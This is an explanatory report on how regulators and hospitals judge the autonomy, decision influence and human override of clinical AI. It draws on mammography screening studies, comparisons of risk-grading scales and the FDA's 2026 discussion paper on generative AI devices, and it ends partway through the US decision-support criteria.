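# How Regulators and Hospitals Judge Autonomy, Effect on Decisions and Human Override in Clinical AI

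## What is being judged, and who judges it

Clinical AI is software, usually trained on large numbers of past cases, that uses a patient's data to do work a clinician would otherwise do, such as reading a scan, estimating risk or calculating a dose. Most systems prompt or advise a doctor, but a few issue results that no doctor checks. Before a system reaches patients, a regulator or certifying body decides whether the manufacturer may sell it, and a hospital or health programme decides whether and how to use it. Both must judge how much the system decides alone, how strongly its output affects care, and whether a clinician can catch and reverse its mistakes.

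Breast cancer screening is a useful running example for these questions because similar software does several different jobs there. In Europe, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The oldest tools, on sale since the early 2000s, marked regions for the radiologist to look at. According to Vara, a Berlin company that makes screening software, they flagged too many harmless findings. Newer tools also grade how suspicious a finding is. Some programmes have tried replacing one of the two radiologists with software. In the most recent use, software reports clearly normal exams on its own, and Vara announced a European certification for this in 2026.

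### Autonomy, effect and override

Autonomy is how much of a clinical task the system completes without a clinician's decision on the individual case. Software that marks suspicious areas has no autonomy, while software acting as second reader has some because it gives its own verdict on every exam, although one radiologist also reads each exam. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) tested a more limited role, an extra reader that could only send cases for further human review. In autonomous triage, the software completes the whole task for exams it calls normal, and radiologists read the rest.

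Effect on decisions is how often and how much the software's output changes what a clinician decides or what happens to the patient. This effect can be large even when the software has no autonomy. If a radiologist with a long queue signs whatever the software suggests, the software determines nearly every result, even though the radiologist formally makes each decision.

The effect on decisions is hard to measure. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study that followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use Vara's viewer, and at least one of the two readers used it for 260,739 women. The viewer tagged clearly unsuspicious exams "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists saw the tag before reading. It also had a "safety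 net" for exams that a radiologist judged unsuspicious but the software rated highly suspicious. In those cases the viewer showed an alert with a location, and the radiologist accepted or rejected the alert.

In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 exams normal. About 5% of them (8,032) still went to a consensus conference, the meeting that decides whether to recall a woman for more tests. This doesn't show that the software influenced decisions on the other 95%, because most screening exams are normal and radiologists would have passed them without the tag. The control group allows a comparison, because the software scored those exams too but kept the result hidden. Of the 107,164 exams it would have tagged normal, 5,454 went to conference, also about 5%. The comparison is crude because radiologists chose which exams to read with AI, and often only one of the two readers saw the tag.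 Still, it gives no sign that the tag made radiologists less suspicious. The tag may have changed how much effort they made. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged exams and 30 seconds on exams with neither tag nor alert, though easy exams would go faster in any case.

Autonomy can also increase sharply with little change in outcomes. Eisemann and colleagues modelled a version of PRAIM in which nobody read the tagged exams. The software decided 56.7% of all exams alone, and the gain in cancer detection over ordinary double reading fell from 17.6% to 16.7%. The model assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams as before, which nobody has shown.

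Override is a clinician's rejection or reversal of the output in an individual case, and it is effective if it catches wrong outputs in practice. Radiologists in PRAIM saw safety-net alerts on 2,233 exams and rejected just over half, so they were evidently free to disagree. The rejection rate cannot establish that their override was effective, because it takes two or three years of follow-up to learn which of those women developed cancer. When no radiologist reads an exam, there is no override at the time of the decision.

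The main threat to effective override is automation bias, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) defines as the human tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. It leads to errors of commission, where the clinician follows wrong advice, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because of a false mark. It also leads to errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software left it unmarked. The FDA adds that the bias grows when there is little time to consider other information.

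A tool's design can limit the bias or make use of it. The safety net activates only after the radiologist has formed a judgement, which Eisemann and colleagues expect to limit the bias. They suggest that the "normal" tag may make use of it, since radiologists may be less inclined to recall a woman whose exam is tagged normal.

### Three meanings of "effect size"

People discussing these systems use "effect size" for three different quantities, and PRAIM has a figure or an example for each.

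One thing being judged is the AI's effect on decisions. Radiologists changed their assessment after a safety-net alert in 1,077 exams, or 0.4% of the AI group. Those changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the cancers found in that group. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

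Regulators and hospitals also consider the consequence of error, meaning how badly a patient could be harmed if someone acts on a wrong output. In breast screening, a false alarm brings a woman back for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, while a missed cancer may surface later at a worse stage. The same software can make both mistakes, and a programme's average benefit does not show how much harm either one does to an individual woman.

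Trials report the statistical size of a benefit. In PRAIM, the adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, the 17.6% gain mentioned earlier, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always become invasive, accounted for roughly 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000. For invasive cancer alone, the interval included zero. The study was also observational, and Vara funded it, as MedTech Dive reported.

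The MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women in Sweden, is stronger evidence but still needs careful reading. Its software assigned exams to one or two radiologists and helped them find cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 29% more cancers detected, 44% less reading work and fewer cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. The trial's final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), show 1.55 of these "interval cancers" per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out a rise of more than 20%, the margin the trial had set, but does not establish a fall.

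### Accuracy and the operating point

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test correctly identifies as having it, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly identifies as not having it. Gommers and colleagues found a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups.

Predictive value runs the other way, from the result to the patient. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and negative predictive value is the same for negative results. Both depend on how common the disease is. Take 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity:

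- The test finds 64 cancers and misses 16.
- It wrongly flags about 149 of the 9,920 healthy women.
- Its positive predictive value is therefore 64 out of 213, or 30%.
- Its negative predictive value is 99.8%.

With ten times as many cancers, the same test would have a positive predictive value of about 82%. A program that called every exam normal would have a negative predictive value of 99.2%, so the test's own negative predictive value is less impressive than it sounds. This matters for autonomous triage because a manufacturer could present a very high negative predictive value that is mostly due to the rarity of cancer.

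Most such systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, or operating point, at which the score becomes a call. This choice sets the balance between misses and false alarms. Vara's software in PRAIM scored each exam between 0 and 1 and used two thresholds, one set to tag about 60% of exams as normal and the other to trigger the safety net on about 1.5%. Exams that scored between the two thresholds got no output.

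An operating point chosen on old data may not suit a new clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 evaluation of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service, found that the data shifted when the system ran live at 12 sites and that the threshold needed recalibrating. In the retrospective part of the study, the system's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. These figures are lower than MASAI's but not directly comparable with them. The British study followed women for 39 months, so it probably counted cancers that a shorter follow-up would have missed, and it scored single readers, whereas MASAI scored a whole screening process.

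### Who decides what

A regulator judges a product for a stated intended use, meaning what it does, for whom and who uses it. In the EU, the manufacturer's label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation establish this use, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019). In US law, intended use depends on the objective intent of those responsible for the labelling, which a product's design or the circumstances of its distribution can also show, according to the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*. The same neural network can therefore be one product when it marks suspicious areas and another when it reports exams on its own.

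In the United States the FDA decides whether a device may go on sale. Software that analyses medical images counts as a device, and FDA guidance includes programs that only mark or grade findings. FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* sorts devices into class I, with minimal potential for harm, class II, with moderate risk, and class III, which covers devices that sustain life, are implants or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Three routes to market matter here:

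- **510(k):** the manufacturer shows that a low- or moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.
- **De Novo:** the FDA classifies a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no such predecessor.
- **Premarket approval:** the manufacturer of a high-risk device must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product.

FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that the 510(k) standard is comparative. Performance data support the comparison, but a hospital cannot take clearance as proof that patients do better with the device than without it.

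Europe has no single device regulator like the FDA. The manufacturer puts a CE mark on a product to declare that it meets EU requirements, which allows it to be sold throughout the single market. Member states designate organisations called notified bodies to assess products. According to EUPATI's *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment*, a notified body must approve devices in classes IIa, IIb and III before they can carry the mark, usually after auditing the manufacturer's quality system and, depending on the device, reviewing its technical files. National authorities supervise the notified bodies. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, explains in *Designation of notified bodies* that authorities from three member states jointly evaluate each candidate.

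Other rules can still limit how a product is used after regulators allow its sale. US states license clinicians and regulate medical practice, and an FDA decision on a product does not override that authority. In Europe, screening programme guidelines can require two human readers, and a programme bound by such a guideline cannot leave exams to software alone, even if the software's certificate allows it.

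Hospitals and screening sites then decide who uses the system, on which cases and at what point in the work. Their choices can invalidate the regulator's assumptions. Some PRAIM radiologists read the "normal" exams in Vara's viewer and switched to other software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. The safety net, which is half the product, therefore could not alert them on the exams that needed it most.

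### When humans step in

Human oversight can happen before the system's output takes effect, while the system is acting, or afterwards. This timing is a clearer guide than the labels given to each kind of oversight. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "human-in-the-loop" for review before action, in which a clinician considers each output before it affects the patient. It uses "human-on-the-loop" for supervision during action, in which the system works while people watch and intervene when something goes wrong. The paper reserves such supervision for low-risk work such as processing reports of non-serious side effects, so autonomous triage in cancer screening already fits its scheme poorly. It also uses "human-in-command" for ultimate authority over the system, but its clinical example has a researcher approving or rejecting each prediction, which is hard to distinguish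 from review before action.

Audits review cases after they are completed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for bleeding on head scans, where a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a safety officer watches for declining performance. An audit may come too late for a patient whose scan the software misread, but it can lead a hospital to change the software's threshold, retrain it or stop using it. The paper also warns of oversight that gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. A radiologist who must approve every output but has only seconds for each would be in that position.

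Medicine accepted devices that act without case-by-case approval long before current AI. Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators have analysed the heart's signals and delivered therapy in a closed loop for decades (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2023, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices in Europe*). Some insulin systems also measure glucose, calculate a dose and drive the pump. No cardiologist could approve a defibrillator shock in the seconds available, so people control the device by testing it, programming it and checking its records later. A mammogram can wait for a radiologist, so the argument for leaving the radiologist out rests on workload and accuracy, and a regulator can ask for more evidence before accepting it.

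### Two kinds of explanation

An explanation is information about why the system gave a particular output for a particular patient. Some models are interpretable by design, because a clinician can follow the calculation. One example is a risk score that adds points for age, blood pressure and smoking, and the sum is its explanation.

Deep neural networks don't directly show how they reach a score, so developers add explanations afterwards, such as a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the score, or a simpler model that imitates the network on similar cases. These explanations are estimates of what the network did, and they can be convincing but wrong. Li and colleagues observed in 2023 that the EU's Medical Device Regulation did not require a device to provide explanations, only to be safe and to perform as intended. Gaube and colleagues suggest, with justified caution, that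 explainability "may" be a prerequisite for effective oversight.

Vara's safety net gives a partial explanation by marking the suspicious region. The radiologist still has to work out what is suspicious about it, but can check that region on the image. A "normal" tag marks no region, so it gives the radiologist no specific area to check.

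## Scales for grading autonomy and the consequences of error

The same score can produce the "normal" tag in PRAIM or a "normal" report that no radiologist checks. The unchecked report should be tested more rigorously, and regulators need a way to decide how much more. Since 2014, regulators, doctors' organisations and researchers have proposed several scales for this. Some grade only the software's role in the decision, while others also grade the harm a wrong output could do, so a product that ranks high on one scale can rank lower on another.

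### The Forum's risk table

The best-known scheme comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which regulators from the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere agree on common approaches. Its 2014 framework applies to software that is a medical device in its own right, as opposed to software inside a machine such as a pump. A manufacturer finds the row that fits the patient's situation and the column that fits the purpose of the output:

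| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV software has the greatest potential impact on patients and category I the least.

A situation is critical when timely, accurate diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. Serious situations typically involve diseases that progress at a moderate pace and are often curable, and a short delay would not normally be fatal. In non-serious situations, the disease is minor or progresses slowly and predictably.

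An output counts as treating or diagnosing if someone will use it for immediate or near-term action, including screening for a disease. It drives management if it aids a diagnosis or treatment, or if it triages patients to guide the next test. It informs management if it only gathers relevant information or sets out options.

The table has no column for software that acts alone. The Forum's examples for category IV include image analysis that distinguishes a stroke caused by a clot from one caused by bleeding, so that a doctor can decide whether to order a clot-dissolving drug. Software that ordered the drug itself would also be in category IV, because that is the highest category.

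The American Medical Association (AMA) objected to this gap when the FDA planned to keep using the table for machine learning. In a letter on the FDA's 2019 proposals, it complained that the table does not account for whether anyone can intervene when a fully autonomous system is running. The AMA's *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes* summarises the letter.

A later Forum document, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), also covers software inside machines. It advises manufacturers on describing a product fully enough to identify its particular hazards. It supplements the 2014 table without offering a new set of numbered categories.

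The Forum's categories have no legal force of their own. In Europe, the Medical Device Coordination Group's 2019 guidance matches them to device classes. Software that diagnoses or treats in a critical situation goes into class III, the highest. Software goes into class IIb if it drives management in a critical situation or diagnoses or treats in a serious one, and everything else in the table goes into class IIa. The nine cells fall into only three classes, so a tool that lists treatment options for a minor illness is in the same class as one that guides the next test for a serious disease.

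### Levels of autonomy

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak (2020), in *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence*, a comment in Lancet Digital Health, borrowed the idea of numbered levels from self-driving cars. They illustrated all five with a mammogram:

1. The software highlights high-risk regions.
2. It gives a risk score, which a clinician interprets.
3. It recommends whether to do a biopsy, and a clinician is always available as backup.
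4. It makes the same recommendation with no clinician as backup.
5. It does what level 4 does, in all populations and health systems.

Levels 4 and 5 differ in where the software works, and it is equally independent of clinicians at both. Bitterman and colleagues also assigned liability by level, with the clinician liable at levels 1 and 2, liability depending on the case at level 3, and the developer liable at levels 4 and 5. Provider groups are pressing the FDA to hold developers responsible for generative AI devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

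The AMA has its own taxonomy, written for billing. It maintains the codes that US doctors use to charge for procedures, and since 2022 an appendix to those codes has sorted AI by how much of the doctor's work the machine does. Assistive software detects relevant data without analysing it. Augmentative software analyses or measures the data in a clinically meaningful way. In both cases a clinician must still interpret the result and report it. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches its own conclusions, and the AMA divides it into three levels:

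- **Level I:** the software offers a diagnosis or management options, and a clinician must act to put them into effect.
- **Level II:** it starts the diagnosis or management itself, but alerts a clinician who has an opportunity to override it.
- **Level III:** it starts management, and a clinician who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it.

This taxonomy is the only one of these schemes whose levels depend on override. It grades only the opportunity to override, so a hospital could meet the description of level II with an alert that nobody has time to read. The taxonomy also doesn't measure harm. That is reasonable for billing, because a doctor's share of the work doesn't depend on how dangerous a mistake would be, but it makes the labels a poor guide to safety.

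### The CORE-MD score

CORE-MD, an EU-funded consortium on evidence for medical devices, proposed a score with three domains in *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device software* (Rademakers, Biasin, Bruining and colleagues, 2025). Clinical association is how firmly research links the software's output to the patient's condition. Technical performance is how reliably the software turns its input into the right output. Clinical performance is whether the output is useful for the patients and purpose in question.

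If the total is high, the manufacturer should carry out extensive clinical investigations before approval. If it is low, a regulator could accept less evidence before approval in return for more once the product is on sale. Two stroke tools that do the same job could get different scores if one relies on a well-established sign and the other on a pattern not previously linked to stroke. The score is therefore more useful for deciding how much to study a product than whether a clinician must be present when it runs. It is a proposal, and European law does not require its use.

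### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). Such devices are hard to fit into older schemes because users can ask them almost anything and the answers vary. According to the FDA's web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It changes no policy, sets no expectations for future applications and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

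The paper grades each function of a device on two axes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, gives a detailed account. The activity axis has four steps:

1. **Non-directive information**, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
2. **Action-directing information**, such as a pointed push to seek emergency care.
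3. **Supervised action**, where the software acts and a clinician oversees it.
4. **Autonomous action**, where it acts with no clinician involved.

The other axis grades the consequence of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both axes, so an autonomous function ranks highest only if its errors could also be severe. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting orders for thrombolysis, the clot-dissolving treatment for stroke. Thrombolysis can kill a patient whose stroke comes from a bleed. Functions that only provide information can also rank high. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is near the bottom of the grid, but advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit, or on how to adjust a daily insulin dose, is near the top.

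In the strep example, the position on the consequence axis depends on which error someone considers. A test has already confirmed the infection, so the obvious error is an unnecessary or unsuitable course of tablets. But if the software overlooks a penicillin allergy, the same function could cause a fatal reaction. A single position has to cover both errors, and a manufacturer would prefer to describe the milder one.

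Several features can change where a function falls on the grid. WSGR, a law firm, notes that the same output may carry a different risk if it goes to a patient instead of a professional, or to a generalist instead of a specialist. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is concerned that patients may be less able to tell whether an output is reliable. Similarly, a measurement may be dangerous if the user cannot check it, even if it does not come with a recommendation to act.

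Conversations need to be assessed separately because they can shift from general information to medical advice. A patient might ask what a drug is for, then mention dizziness, and a few messages later get advice to stop taking it. The FDA would assess such tools on realistic sequences of messages, so a harmless first message would not determine the grade. It would also count both missed and unnecessary escalations, since a chatbot that sent every patient to an emergency department would never miss a heart attack but would still do harm.

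The grid has few authorised products to apply to so far, and people disagree about whether there are any. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device enabled by generative AI. Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to patients, while fixed rules determine the clinical content. Whether it counts as a generative AI device depends on whether one considers the whole product or only the part that determines the clinical content. The FDA's grid would grade each function separately.

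### Ten benchmarks and five kinds of clinical test

A function's position on the grid would influence how much evidence the FDA expects. The agency reasons that nobody can test every input to an open-ended system, so it suggests testing competencies, as licensing bodies do with doctors. The tests would be run on the finished device as users will encounter it, because instructions, safeguards and the interface can change how the underlying model performs.

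Testing would begin with benchmarking, which takes place outside clinical care. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a manufacturer would use those that suit the device's intended use and risk:

| Group | Element | Examples of what a tester would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Slow escalation as a case develops, false reassurance, too many or too few referrals |
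| Safety | Staying within scope | Manipulation by users, drift over a long conversation, needless refusals |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where evidence is contested or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and task fidelity | Errors on guidelines, drug interactions, contraindications or special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
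| Clinical proficiency | Measurement and calculation | Wrong doses for weight or kidney function, unit errors, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language that is too difficult or coercive, lack of empathy, encouragement of automation bias |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Different answers after a repeat, a rewording or a change in input order |
| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Worse results for some demographic groups, dialects, accents or literacy levels |
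| Agentic conduct | Planning and tool use | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, no human checkpoint before an irreversible step |

The last element applies only to agentic devices, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps or use other software. It is also the element most closely related to human override, because a checkpoint before an irreversible step lets a person stop the system. A benchmark can establish that the checkpoint exists, but that doesn't show whether the clinician there will notice a bad order.

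The manufacturer would set its methods and pass marks in advance, and the judges of the answers, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a pass mark should come from the device's design requirements, but that the FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary.

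Benchmarks may miss problems that arise with real patients, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, which Innolitics ranks by rising rigour and patient exposure:

1. A retrospective evaluation runs the device on records of real patients, with synthetic cases where data are scarce.
2. In shadow deployment, the device runs in a live clinic but its outputs do not reach patient care.
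3. Trained actors play patients and interact with the device.
4. Clinicians judge its outputs on real cases, either knowing or not knowing where each output came from.
5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial, follows patients as the device is in use.

Not every device would need a prospective study. This matters because retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment cannot measure a device's effect on decisions, since nobody treating the patient sees the output. The hidden scores in PRAIM's control group had the same limitation. Clinician adjudication can show whether experts agree with an output, but a busy doctor may accept one that an expert panel would reject.

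According to WSGR, the FDA recognises that it may sometimes be right to study the clinician and the software together. The FDA also asks whether to compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, which might be unaided judgement, a long wait for a specialist or nothing. That choice could decide the result, because a chatbot that is worse than a cardiologist may still be better than a three-month wait for one. A regulator who accepts the comparison with the wait will authorise more autonomous products.

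The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which has argued for this since 2024 and sells services to manufacturers, expects it to save companies money and give the FDA more evidence. It fairly points out that a premarket study captures only one version of a changing product. Lenz is more doubtful that it will happen, because FDA guidance has allowed a similar exchange for other devices and in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use it. The case for it is also weaker when errors are more serious. Monitoring can reveal that software overprescribes antibiotics while the harm to patients is still modest, but for thrombolysis the first sign of a fault might be a fatal bleed.

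### The same four functions on each scale

The table below compares four functions based on the FDA's examples. The FDA entries follow Innolitics' account, and the rest are inferences from each scheme's definitions. The CORE-MD entries are the least certain, because that score also depends on the evidence behind a particular product.

| Function | Forum table | Bitterman and colleagues | AMA billing taxonomy | CORE-MD | FDA discussion paper |
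|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a doctor a patient's cardiovascular risk score | I or II | Level 2 | Augmentative | Probably low for a long-established score | Non-directive, low risk |
| Tells a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care | III, or IV if this counts as diagnosis | Level 4 | Autonomous, but no level fits | Probably high | Action-directing, high consequence |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep without a clinician | II or III | Level 4 | Autonomous, level III | Probably moderate | Autonomous action, lower consequence |
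| Starts thrombolysis orders for stroke without a clinician | IV | Level 4 | Autonomous, level III | Probably high | Autonomous action, severe consequence |

Neither Bitterman and colleagues' scale nor the AMA's considers how severe the consequences of an error would be, so both give the same grade to software used for decisions about antibiotics for a sore throat and thrombolysis for a stroke. A hospital that used either scale to decide how closely to supervise its software would supervise the two equally.

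The chest pain adviser shows a less obvious disagreement between the scales over who counts as the human in control. Bitterman and colleagues put a recommendation with no clinician behind it at level 4, alongside software that prescribes. On the FDA's activity axis, the adviser is two steps below autonomous prescribing because the patient still decides whether to go to hospital. The AMA's levels assume that a clinician can implement or contest the output, but no clinician is involved here. For a frightened person at home who cannot check the advice, Bitterman's grade seems more accurate. Under the FDA's scheme, only the consequence axis raises the adviser to a similar level of concern.

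Autonomous triage in breast screening is also hard to place on the FDA's scale. When the software reports a mammogram as normal, the woman's screening round ends and nobody looks at her images again. Yet someone who read the activity axis literally might call the report non-directive information, because it doesn't include an order or a recommendation. Vara's product predates the discussion paper and is outside its scope, but a generative system that writes normal radiology reports would raise the same problem. The Forum's table fits this case better because it counts screening for a disease as diagnosis, and the AMA would call the software autonomous.

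### Whether the axes are independent

A two-axis grid works best if each axis measures something separate. Lenz compares the FDA's version with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On this reading, the activity axis represents probability, because humans oversee software less as it approaches full autonomy, which makes wrong outputs more likely to cause harm.

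That holds for a single system if nothing else changes. It need not hold when a regulator compares different systems, because the probability of harm from wrong outputs has roughly three parts:

*probability of harm = chance that the output is wrong × chance that someone acts on a wrong output × chance that acting on it causes harm*

Autonomy determines only the middle part, which is 1 when the software acts alone. Suppose an autonomous prescriber takes one wrong action per 1,000 cases, while an advisory tool is wrong in 50 cases per 1,000. If doctors reject half of the tool's wrong suggestions, they act on the other 25. The advisory tool is lower on the activity axis but leads to 25 times as many wrong actions. Doctors would have to catch 98% of its mistakes to match the prescriber's rate.

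The FDA could reasonably reply that the grid helps it decide how much evidence to ask for before anyone knows a product's error rate. The assumption that less oversight calls for more testing is a sensible starting point, but it becomes misleading if a hospital treats a low position on the axis as evidence that a product is safe.

The user's ability to check an output is harder to place, because it has no axis of its own. The FDA is considering whether to move patient-facing functions up the consequence axis on the ground that patients cannot assess the output. Yet a wrong insulin dose does the same damage whether a patient or a nurse accepts it. The user affects the chance that the mistake is noticed first, which is a matter of effective override and belongs with probability. In 2014 the Forum made an adjustment similar to the one the FDA is considering, counting a serious situation as critical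 if lay people would use the software without specialist support.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and model developers, opposes treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) contrasts a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The Chamber wants the consequence axis to reflect the whole path from output to action, including how urgent the case is and who reviews the output. The contrast is sound, but the proposal would count human review on both the autonomy and consequence axes. A manufacturer could then lower its product's grade twice by adding a reviewer, even one who approved everything. Grading separately how easily a person can check the output would avoid this, though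 it would make the diagram less tidy.

### Judging directiveness

Wording is an unreliable guide to how strongly an output directs its user. The FDA would judge directiveness by substance and on a continuum, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. The Chamber agrees, but notes that manufacturers would learn from this only what fails to lower a grade. It asks for positive criteria with worked examples from different fields of medicine. Without them, two companies could describe similar products differently, and two FDA reviewers could disagree about both.

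Doctors often use cardiovascular risk scores with treatment thresholds, so a score can direct care even though the FDA gives it as an example of non-directive information. British guidance, for instance, has long advised offering a statin to people whose ten-year risk is 10% or more. A doctor who follows it will respond to a score of 11% much as they would to a message recommending a statin. Without the guideline, the same score might only lead to a discussion. A reviewer who has only the product's text and stated intended use therefore cannot tell how directive the software will be.

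Conversational tools are harder to grade because a reviewer must also choose which part of the exchange to grade. If the grade is based on the most directive message in any realistic conversation, nearly every medical chatbot will count as action-directing. If it is based on the typical message, a tool that occasionally tells someone to stop a vital drug may count as merely informative. The benchmark for staying within scope would help by measuring how often a tool goes beyond its scope, but the FDA would still have to decide how often that must happen to change the grade.

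### Why no scale measures influence

All five schemes classify a role or a product, and none measures the effect on decisions. Two programs could therefore both be rated level 2 on Bitterman's scale even if doctors ignored one and followed the other almost every time.

There are practical reasons for the omission. A regulator needs a grade before deciding what studies to require, but influence can only be measured in a study. Influence also varies between hospitals, since the same suggestion may carry more weight with a junior doctor at night than with a specialist who has time to think. A manufacturer controls the wording and layout of its product but has little control over staffing. A company could also hardly state in its product's intended use that it expects doctors to follow the software without checking.

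These reasons justify assigning a first grade without measuring influence, but they don't justify leaving the grade unchanged afterwards. Before a product goes on sale, experiments can measure how much its advice changes clinicians' decisions, and once it is in use, a hospital can record when clinicians accept or override that advice. The AMA has moved somewhat in this direction. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA*, an article for Becker's Hospital Review, that the association's new framework for agentic AI requires such systems to earn clinical authority through evidence. The framework treats autonomy as something a system can gain over time, whereas the grids place a system according to what it is designed to do.

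### What a position on the grid would lead to

Manufacturers care about the grid mainly for the regulatory requirements that might follow from it, and the FDA has said little about those. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies three gaps. The grid does not help a developer decide whether its software is a medical device. The FDA has not described how much evidence it would expect for each region. It is also unclear how positions on the grid relate to the existing device classes I, II and III. A company with software that prescribes antibiotics autonomously could roughly place it on the grid and still not know whether to plan a trial.

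The Chamber supports using the axes to guide risk management and evidence, but argues that they should not decide a device's class or its route to market, which existing law already governs. It also warns of cliff edges, where a small difference in how a device is described greatly changes its regulatory burden, and companies design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber's members would benefit from lighter requirements, but the warning is plausible. If supervised action needed far less evidence than autonomous action, a company could add an approval button that clinicians press without reading and call its product supervised. Giving credit for human override only if it worked in testing would remove much of that incentive.

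According to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. The FDA's grid fits that description, but many other grids would too, so the principle alone doesn't settle the disputes about placement. The AMA's earlier complaint about the Forum's table is a more specific test. On paper, the FDA's activity axis passes it by separating supervised from autonomous action.

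The FDA does not appear to have answered the comments publicly. Before the comment period closed on 19 October, the health department's spokesperson told MedTech Dive only that the paper would inform future guidance. Covington expects that guidance to take months or years, noting that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to key guidance only several years later. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support still applies, and Arnold & Porter point out that its tests do not exactly match the new grid.

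## What the law requires of the clinician's review

The FDA's January 2026 guidance interprets a law that exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main US statute on medical devices. The section excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if, among other conditions, a clinician can review the basis of its recommendations. In the EU, software that informs clinical decisions is a device whether or not anyone can review its basis, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will require manufacturers to design for human oversight.

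### The four US criteria

Software avoids being a device under section 520(o)(1)(E) only if it meets all four criteria:

1. Its manufacturer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
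3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the manufacturer does not intend anyone to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

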